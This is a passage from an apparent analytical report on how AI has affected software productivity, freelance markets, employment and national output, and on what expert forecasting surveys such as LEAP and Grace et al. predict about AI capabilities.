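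AI tools have improved much since then. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers using newer tools on more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less. Neither estimate rules out a slowdown, since both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time.

METR thinks the true gain is probably larger and calls its data unreliable, because the people and tasks that AI would help most tended to be missing from the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

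Suppose a developer has one such task, which takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it, and nine others that take four hours each either way. AI then cuts the total from 56 hours to 38, a saving of 32%. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, the trial finds no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

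Time saved can also differ from value added. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as opposed to how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher might spend minutes using AI to build a dashboard that would take days by hand, but the dashboard may be worth little if the researcher would never have bothered to build it without AI.

### A company that set out to double its developers' output

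In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its developers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each developer got accepted per month. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month:

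| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The doubling also reflects other changes at the company. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. They estimated what would have happened anyway from developers at the company whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the company's April 2026 level of use.

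However, the developers chose when to start, and eager ones may have changed their working habits at the same time. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows as people use AI more.

The typical change also got larger, and the number of new features rose faster than the total. This is evidence against gaming, which a numerical target encourages and which could include splitting one change into several. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. None of these checks measures the value of the additional code.

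Reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, and the company filled the gap mostly with AI reviewers. The number of changes that no person reviewed therefore grew roughly ninefold:

3.1 × 32% / 11% ≈ 9

The share of code changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so a sudden drop in quality is unlikely. But the reversal rate is a poor predictor of whether code will be hard to maintain in two years.

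Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose from about $1.60 to $19, which is still small compared with a developer's salary. The company set no limit on this spending and had many new code projects, and He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

### From writing code to releasing software

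Users benefit from a pull request only once the software is released. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at each stage of development for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

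The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output after adopting AI (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. He and colleagues observed a doubling in pull requests, a stage between commits and releases, so their result is compatible with a much smaller rise in finished software.

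Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to a bottleneck. At each stage, people have to work on the previous stage's output, such as by reviewing a change or preparing a release, and AI has sped up that human work much less. The size of the bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At an elasticity of zero, inputs work only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers. Their estimate is 0.25, which is close to zero.

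As a simplified example, take a single stage in which code and human effort have equal weight. An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3:

output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

| Code | Human effort | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.80 |

Once the amount of code has grown 2.8 times, even an unlimited supply of it adds almost nothing to the output of finished software, and making the human part of the work 50% more productive adds far more. Scores on a coding benchmark could therefore keep rising for years with little effect on finished software, until AI also takes over or speeds up the later stages.

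These figures could have explanations other than the bottleneck. AI makes it easy to start projects that nobody intends to release, which would raise commits even if review caused no delay. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. The data don't show whether this is because the additional apps are poor or because people need more time to discover them.

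### Freelance projects on the benchmark and in the market

Most of the Remote Labor Index's projects come from Upwork freelancers, so Upwork's records are a natural place to look for market evidence on similar work. In a study that OpenAI and Upwork released on November 10, 2026, researchers compared AI-related job postings with others in the same subcategory and month.

MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52% higher, but offered hourly rates only 1.5% higher. AI-related hourly contracts also ran to about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. These results come from different contracts but are consistent, since a 52% larger budget buys about 50% more hours at nearly equal rates. AI-related projects seem to involve more work at about the same hourly pay.

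The researchers describe these as associations, and clients with large projects may be more likely to ask for AI skills. A comparison of postings also misses jobs that clients gave to an AI instead of advertising. The price and hours data end in April 2026, when the best published scores on the Remote Labor Index were still in single digits, so the study can't show what happens to demand now that an agent can complete 41.3% of the index's projects.

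OpenAI and Upwork both have an interest in the finding that AI brings freelancers more work, because OpenAI sells the technology and Upwork depends on clients continuing to hire people. Upwork also uses OpenAI's models in its products, according to an OpenAI customer page, and the two companies are partners in AI training certificates. Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, reports that clients' AI agents have begun posting jobs on Upwork for tasks they can't finish themselves, so far without much success.

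Earlier research on freelance platforms found losses as well as gains. *Payrolls to Prompts* reviews several such studies, including one in which demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for skills such as chatbot development held steady or grew. *Who Is AI Replacing?* links the arrival of image generators to a 17% fall in job posts for image creation.

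The market shrank most clearly in content writing, which the Remote Labor Index excludes because AI could already do much of it in 2025. This is what one would expect if benchmark scores predict demand.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* also found that the remaining jobs in automation-prone fields were more complex and better paid. Average pay per job can therefore rise while freelancers as a group lose income. If clients post ten jobs at $100 and ten at $400, the average is $250. If AI replaces all the $100 jobs, the average rises to $400 but total pay falls by a fifth.

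In other fields, growth in volume has outweighed falling prices. Upwork (2026) reports that the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total earnings rose by about 65%. However, this growth is in work labelled as AI, some of which may have replaced ordinary design work.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

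The best-known evidence that AI has affected employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Using US payroll records, they found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Exposure ratings don't show whether these workers' employers used AI.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) extends this research to April 2026, with records from 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million of the workers in the sample in late 2022. The table shows annual employment growth since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022:

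| | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22 to 25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |

At these rates, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations falls about 18% behind that of young workers in the least exposed over nearly three and a half years. The gap for all ages is about 3%. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample, and the most exposed fifth of occupations had 38% of all employment. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, an 18% shortfall among those in the most exposed jobs would equal about 0.5% of total employment. A serious problem for people starting their careers can therefore have little effect on total employment.

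Researchers still disagree about whether AI is the cause. A study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, included in the lab's review, found the same age pattern in Denmark. But Danish firms that encouraged their staff to use AI changed no differently from firms that didn't. If AI were replacing young workers, the decline should be larger where employers promote its use.

This is a serious objection, but encouragement is a rough measure of use because employees also take up AI on their own. A firm might also hire fewer beginners because it expects AI to improve, regardless of how its staff use it today. By contrast, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found in US data that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't.

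Remote work is another possible cause. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that it could explain the falling share of juniors among new hires in exposed jobs, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a decline after allowing for remote work and interest rates. How people use AI also seems to matter. In the Stanford data, young workers did worse in occupations where users hand over whole tasks to AI, but there was no clear pattern where people and AI work together. This fits the view that AI is replacing some beginners, though other differences between the occupations could also explain the result.

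### Fewer vacancies, few dismissals

Changes in hiring can appear in job advertisements before they appear in payrolls. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports on a French index from the credit insurer Coface and a research observatory, the OEM. In the third quarter of 2026, growth in French vacancies since late 2022 was 12.4% weaker for jobs with 10 percentage points more exposure to AI than others in the same sector. The figures for Germany and Sweden were 10.8% and 10.2%. The French data show no significant relationship before ChatGPT's release, but the researchers don't claim to have proved that AI is the cause.

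Unlike employment in the payroll data, French vacancies fell at every level of experience, by 14% for jobs requiring less than a year and 16% for those requiring more than four. These findings can both be right because a firm that stops hiring accountants still employs the experienced ones it has, so employment falls first among the young people it would have hired. Dagens PS's *AI:s framfart märks redan i Sverige* describes this combination in Sweden, where vacancies in exposed jobs have weakened but employment has worsened only for workers aged 22 to 25.

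Employers give similar accounts. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) summarizes 66 interviews that Anthropic's economists conducted at 58 US companies. Only two companies had abolished a job and dismissed someone because of automation, but two-thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would without AI. Nine had cut contractors, and one financial company had let go of well over a hundred abroad. US employment figures would not show those losses.

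All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, and the economists did not choose them at random, so the proportions may not hold at other companies. Employers also cannot observe how many people they would have hired without AI.

An OECD employer study, reported in Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям*, found that 11% of firms using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of firms that don't use it. Among the firms using AI, 39% had added staff. This is some evidence against mass dismissals, but it doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be more likely to invest in AI.

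Garicano notes in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off* that US unemployment is 4.1%, only half a point higher than when ChatGPT appeared. That rules out a collapse in employment so far, but it is weak evidence on whether hiring has slowed for one age group in a limited set of occupations.

### National productivity

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years, so productivity growth has not sped up as AI has improved. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also found no break in the growth trend of total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labor and capital.

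In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centers has also added about 0.3% to US GDP, or about 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. The gain is small for so much investment because most of the money goes to imports. If a company spends $100 on a data center and $70 of that goes to foreign equipment, the direct addition to GDP is only $30.

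These gains come from building and financing AI, so they would appear even if the finished data centers did no useful work. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large". In Upwork's press release, the Stanford economist Nick Bloom describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, most of whom reported little measurable impact from AI so far.

The Stanford lab also tracks 12 indicators of explosive AI-driven growth. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three mild evidence and two strong evidence. One of those two is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. That share has been rising since long before AI could do office work, so the rise is weak evidence of an effect from AI.

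The developer studies also give reason to expect small national effects. Suppose an occupation accounts for 2% of the economy's output and AI helps it produce 30% more over three years. National output then rises by about 0.2% a year, too little to detect in quarterly statistics.

### Why high scores have had modest effects

Timing explains some of the gap. The third quarter ended before Claude Fable 5.2 appeared, and the developer and Upwork data are older still. In early 2026 there was hardly any gap between the Remote Labor Index and the economic data, when the best agent completed 4% of the index's projects. GDPval is harder to reconcile with the economic data, because its top win-or-tie rate had already reached 70.9% in December 2025.

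Delay is a weaker explanation for the difference between commits and releases, because Demirer and colleagues measured both for the same developers. It could explain the difference only if new code took many months to reach a release.

Review time fits the software evidence better. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to acceptance. Review is also slow in GDPval's estimates, at almost two hours per result. But the amount of human review is partly a choice. The company kept increasing its output by letting AI do more of the checking, and the resulting loss of quality may not be visible yet.

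How much checking a firm can safely skip depends on the model's reliability, which was still low on APEX-Agents in early 2026. If nobody knows which results are wrong, someone has to check them all. Improving a model from 70% to 90% correct may therefore save little review time, while a model that fails rarely enough for spot checks could save most of it. Better models would then bring small economic gains for a long time, followed by a large one.

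Missing context probably matters too. A study by He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022 but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, where more of the relevant knowledge may exist only in people's heads. METR's 2025 finding that AI slowed experienced developers fits this pattern. But the newer projects also used more modern programming technology, so the age of the code may not fully explain the difference.

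There is good evidence that companies need time to reorganize. At the company He and colleagues studied, output hardly moved when the executive announced the target. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and doubled only after about nine months of use. Models were improving over the same months, and the researchers could not separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience.

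According to Qubit, the most successful companies in Anthropic's interviews had redesigned work around AI, for instance by making one person or a small team responsible for a whole process. Others got stuck because building a good system takes experts, who have little desire to automate their own jobs. Some employees also use the time they save for themselves. One manager complained that staff were spending ten freed hours a week walking their dogs, which benefits them but adds nothing to measured output.

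Improvement on existing benchmarks will help least with the tasks they leave out. No coding test requires a model to find out what customers want or persuade them to try a new app, and the flat usage in the app stores suggests that these tasks have not become much easier.

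## Expert surveys about what AI will be able to do

Benchmarks cover only work that someone has built a test for, and records of AI in use describe the recent past. Researchers therefore ask experts to estimate what AI will be able to do across all kinds of work. The answers depend on whom they ask, how they word the questions and how they combine the replies. Each of these choices can shift the main forecast date by years, and a difference in wording has shifted one such date by decades.

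### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. They asked in two ways when machines would outperform people at all work.

Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The researchers told both groups to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

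| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the forecast date for occupations was more than 60 years later than the date for tasks in all three rounds of the survey (2016, 2022 and 2023).

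Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made their final answer later. They may also have been more likely to picture physical work, or to consider adoption despite being told not to.

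Another possible reason is that respondents see a job as more than its tasks, as many economists do. But noticing a missing invoice and calling the supplier is also a task, so a machine that can do every task can do that too. Respondents may have thought only of the tasks that are easiest to name.

The gap matters to anyone who uses these dates for economic purposes. Someone who starts work in 2026 at age 22 and retires at 67 will retire in 2071. If the date for tasks is right, machines will be able to do all work better and more cheaply than people when that person is 43, but if the date for occupations is right, this won't happen until 45 years after they retire.

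The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the question about tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

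Forecasts changed less on narrower questions. The researchers also asked about 39 specific milestones. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment processing site from scratch by 2028, and expected it to be able to wire a new home in 17 years. For the 32 milestones that were also in the 2022 survey, the expected date moved an average of one year earlier, compared with 13 years earlier for AI being able to do every task.

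The 2023 survey appears to be the latest round with published results. Katja Grace ran another in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace's *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's methods still described the results as coming soon. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, had not published them on its blog by January 2026.

### Three ways to combine the same answers

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. They then averaged the curves. The 2047 date is the year in which the average reached 50%, not the middle respondent's answer.

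An example with three invented respondents shows why this matters. The table gives the chance each assigns to machines being able to do every task by a certain year:

| | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Respondent B | 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Respondent C | 0% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Average | 23% | 45% | 60% | 82% |

The three respondents' curves reach 50% in 2035, 2045 and 2100. The median of these dates is 2045 and their mean is 2060. Averaging the curves, as Grace and colleagues did, gives a date of about 2050. None of these methods is wrong, but a newspaper could report any of the three results as the date experts expect.

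Researchers can also let experts influence one another before combining their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study of AI risks by MIT researchers that used this approach, known as the Delphi method. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks anonymously, read each other's reasoning and revised their ratings over three rounds. This lets experts correct their mistakes, but their answers are no longer independent, so their errors are less likely to cancel out.

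### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month and is due to run for at least three years. This lets the institute see how individuals change their minds and score their short-term forecasts, to help judge whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the panel after its first three surveys, or "waves":

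| Group | Members | Where the institute looked for them |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy experts | 119 | Research organizations such as RAND and Brookings |
| Computer scientists | 76 | Authors of highly cited or top-rated AI papers |
| AI industry employees | 76 | Developers of leading models and staff of well-funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Authors of highly cited work and attendees of conferences on AI |
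| Superforecasters | 60 | People with the best records in forecasting tournaments |
| General public | About 1,400 | Mostly engaged participants in the institute's earlier studies |

The first four groups make up the 339 experts. They are a broader group than Grace and colleagues' respondents, who were all AI researchers and, according to the paper, not experts in forecasting.

About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people in the institute's four pools of potential experts completed a survey. This low participation matters because the respondents were not typical of the people invited. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and the institute's definition also covers anyone who works on AI safety. Staff of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents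 but 18% of those invited.

The institute corrects for this by giving some answers more weight than others. To restore effective altruists to 14%, for example, it would count each of their answers half as much as before and everyone else's about 1.2 times as much. If effective altruists forecast 30% on some question and the others 15%, this would lower the average from 19.2% to 17.1%. In practice, reweighting hardly changed LEAP's results. But it can correct only for traits the institute recorded. If, within every group, people who find AI impressive are more likely to join, the results will still be skewed.

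Economists, computer scientists, industry employees and policy experts gave similar forecasts. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, and the public expected less than the experts on most questions. Background mattered more in Grace and colleagues' survey, where researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than other researchers did.

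### Questions with a scoring rule

LEAP pays experts about $167 per survey, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on each one. Forecasters can also win prizes for accuracy. To award these fairly, the institute has to specify in advance what counts as a correct answer, and it uses scoring rules that reward people for reporting what they believe.

The Brier score is one such rule. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% can expect a score of:

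0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Reporting 90% to sound more confident would raise the expected score to 0.25.

One of LEAP's questions is what share of US work hours generative AI will assist. The median expert forecast 18% in 2030, up from an estimated 4.1% in November 2024. The median member of the public forecast 10%. The middle half of the experts gave central estimates between 9% and 30%. Individual experts were uncertain over about the same range. The median expert saw a 25% chance that the share would be 9% or less and a 25% chance that it would be more than 28%.

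When the experts answered, LEAP showed them a figure of 2%, from an earlier version of the study that produced the 4.1% estimate. They were therefore forecasting a ninefold increase from that figure, not the roughly fourfold increase that Murphy and colleagues report. They might have given a higher forecast if they had seen the later figure.

It will also be hard to tell which forecasts were right. According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market page that reproduces the question, the answer will come from a future edition of the same St. Louis Fed study or from a similar study chosen by a panel appointed by the institute. The later version of the original study gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and 4.1% is only its midpoint. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, so the choice of method could change the result as much as all the growth that experts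 expect by 2030.

The forecast is also about how much AI will be used, not what it will be able to do. In an assisted hour, AI could have written a whole report or corrected one paragraph.

The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The middle half of the forecasts ranged from a 4% fall to a 5% rise. Murphy and colleagues didn't ask the experts how much of the slowdown AI would cause.

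An open forecasting tournament has produced gloomier forecasts. Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) and the forecasting platform Metaculus started it in April 2026, and members of the public can enter alongside professional forecasters. In the first results, after two weeks, participants predicted that total US employment would fall by 1.9% by 2030 and 3.4% by 2035. People who choose to enter a tournament on labor automation may expect more of it than others do. But the tournament also came later than LEAP's early waves and covered all jobs, so self-selection may not explain the difference.

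### How a share of votes became a probability

One of LEAP's first questions described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and completes years of research in days or weeks. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

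The experts had not given those probabilities. The institute had instead asked them to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake. The blogger titotal then worked out its consequences and discussed them with the institute.

A forecast of how a vote will divide is not a forecast of what the vote is about. Suppose an expert sees only a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert thinks 80% of the panel will say so. If it doesn't, the expert thinks 15% will choose "rapid" anyway, because people interpret the scenarios differently. The expected share of votes is:

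0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%

Another expert gives rapid progress a 27% chance but trusts the panel more, expecting 80% of its members to choose "rapid" if that is correct and none to choose it otherwise. This expert would answer 21.6% (80% of 27%). The two experts give almost the same answer, although one thinks rapid progress is nearly three times as likely as the other does.

The institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction fixes the description, but it can't establish what the experts believed. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question as asking for a probability, and others may have done the same, so the published average could mix answers to different questions.

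The institute asked in this way because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a direct forecast hard to score, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that the mistake had no large effect on the report's main findings, because each rested on several pieces of evidence. That is fair, since the forecast of work hours, for example, doesn't depend on the scenarios. But few of LEAP's early questions were about AI progress in general, and the scenario question was one of the most quotable. titotal suggested asking experts for both their own probability and a forecast of the panel's vote, so that researchers would have a direct answer and one they could score.

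Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so anyone who expected less had no suitable option. By presenting this much progress as slow, the question may have led people to expect more.

### Forecasts about AI research

If AI speeds up AI development, forecasts based on past progress could be far too low. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters about this possibility (METR, 2025). With so few people, one or two unusual answers can noticeably change a group's result.

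LEAP asked its much larger panel related questions in its fourth survey wave, in November and December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

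Other questions in the same wave were about what AI would do to the companies that build and use it:

| Forecast by the median expert | Earlier level | End of 2030 | End of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with up to a year's experience | 7% | About 7% | 7.8% |
| Market value per employee at top AI companies | $14.2 million | $20 million | $32 million |
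| Worldwide capacity of very large data centers | 36 gigawatts | 92 gigawatts | Not reported |

The share of beginners among new hires was 15% in both 2019 and 2023, so the experts were predicting that a recent fall would last. Some attributed the fall to AI and others to the state of the economy. Researchers disagree in the same way about young workers in payroll data, and a correct forecast of the share wouldn't show which explanation is right.

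In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, objects to the institute's summary of the following wave. It disputes the word "bullish" for superforecasters' views on when AI will beat them at forecasting, and says the full report differs greatly from that description. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the value of human forecasters, but its objection is another reason to check a survey's summary against the questions asked.

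### Wave 8: general intelligence by 2050, if it comes

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), using a definition unusually close to an economic one. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as a person would cost to employ.

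The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

It would be easy to misread this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the chances are lower:

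- By 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- By 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the median probability and the median date may come from different people.

The result also can't show whether experts have become more or less optimistic since Grace and colleagues' survey, which put machines' mastery of every task at 2047, because the definitions differ. LEAP's definition is easier to meet in that it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people, but harder in that AI has to beat an excellent professional and a majority of the panel has to agree that it does.

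The same wave included forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80% success. The median expert gave an even chance that AI would reach eight-hour software tasks by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a working week. METR's 80% horizons are usually a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, and if that holds for Astra, AI had roughly reached the eight-hour level by November 2026.

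LEAP also asked how long the 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so some panelists may have seen it before answering.

LEAP first asked this question in Wave 8, so the results can't show how the panel's AGI dates have moved, despite the title of the institute's post. The only question LEAP repeated from 2025 was about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists rate that impact on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture at level 9 ("technology of the millennium").

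| Average expected level, same people both times | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters' forecasts shifted almost twice as far as experts' did, nearly closing the gap between the two groups. Most individuals (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Since the same people answered both times, changes in the panel's membership can't explain these shifts.

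### Later waves: forecasts that depend on the pace of progress

For many questions in its ninth and tenth waves, LEAP collected separate answers for scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. This removes one source of disagreement, because people who expect AI to improve at different rates may still agree on the effects of a given rate.

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, also included an unconditional question, relevant to adoption, about when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert saw a 50% chance of this by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute ruled that this didn't count because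 both models had already been released, so the question remains open despite the government's intervention.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave, from June and July 2026. Experts and superforecasters thought American chatbot users would want an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. These amounts measure a benefit to users that GDP mostly leaves out. A few heavy users could account for much of the average. For example, if nine people would accept $100 and one would want $3,600, the average is $450.

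If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The median expert also sees a one-in-ten chance that this growth will be at least 10%. For emerging and developing economies, the median forecast under rapid progress is close to 6%, not far above their 4.4% growth in 2025. Some panelists argued that robots and AI would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from low-productivity jobs to better ones.

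## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

It will take decades to check LEAP's dates for AGI, but many shorter-term forecasts of AI progress can now be checked. Most forecasts of benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue were too low, some by a wide margin, but growth and jobs have changed little so far, as most forecasters expected.

### Why a well-calibrated forecaster can miss every AI question

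A forecaster's average Brier score over many questions is a track record. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 50 events a 20% chance, and ten of them happen. Each event that happens scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and each one that doesn't scores 0.2² = 0.04, so the average is:

(10 × 0.64 + 40 × 0.04) / 50 = 0.16

This beats the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, meaning events happened exactly as often as the forecasts implied.

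Now suppose that five of the 50 questions were about AI and that all five events happened. The forecaster scored 0.64 on those questions, far worse than someone who always answers 50%. This doesn't show in the overall record because only five of the other 45 events (11%) happened. The forecasts were too low on AI and too high on everything else, and the two errors cancelled out.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as predicted, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were consistently too high or too low.

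Five misses out of five don't prove that the forecaster misjudged AI, because all five outcomes may depend on how fast AI improves. If there is a 20% chance of a fast period in which all five events happen, and otherwise none do, then 20% is the right forecast for each event. A forecaster who gives 20% every time will still miss all five in about one period out of five.

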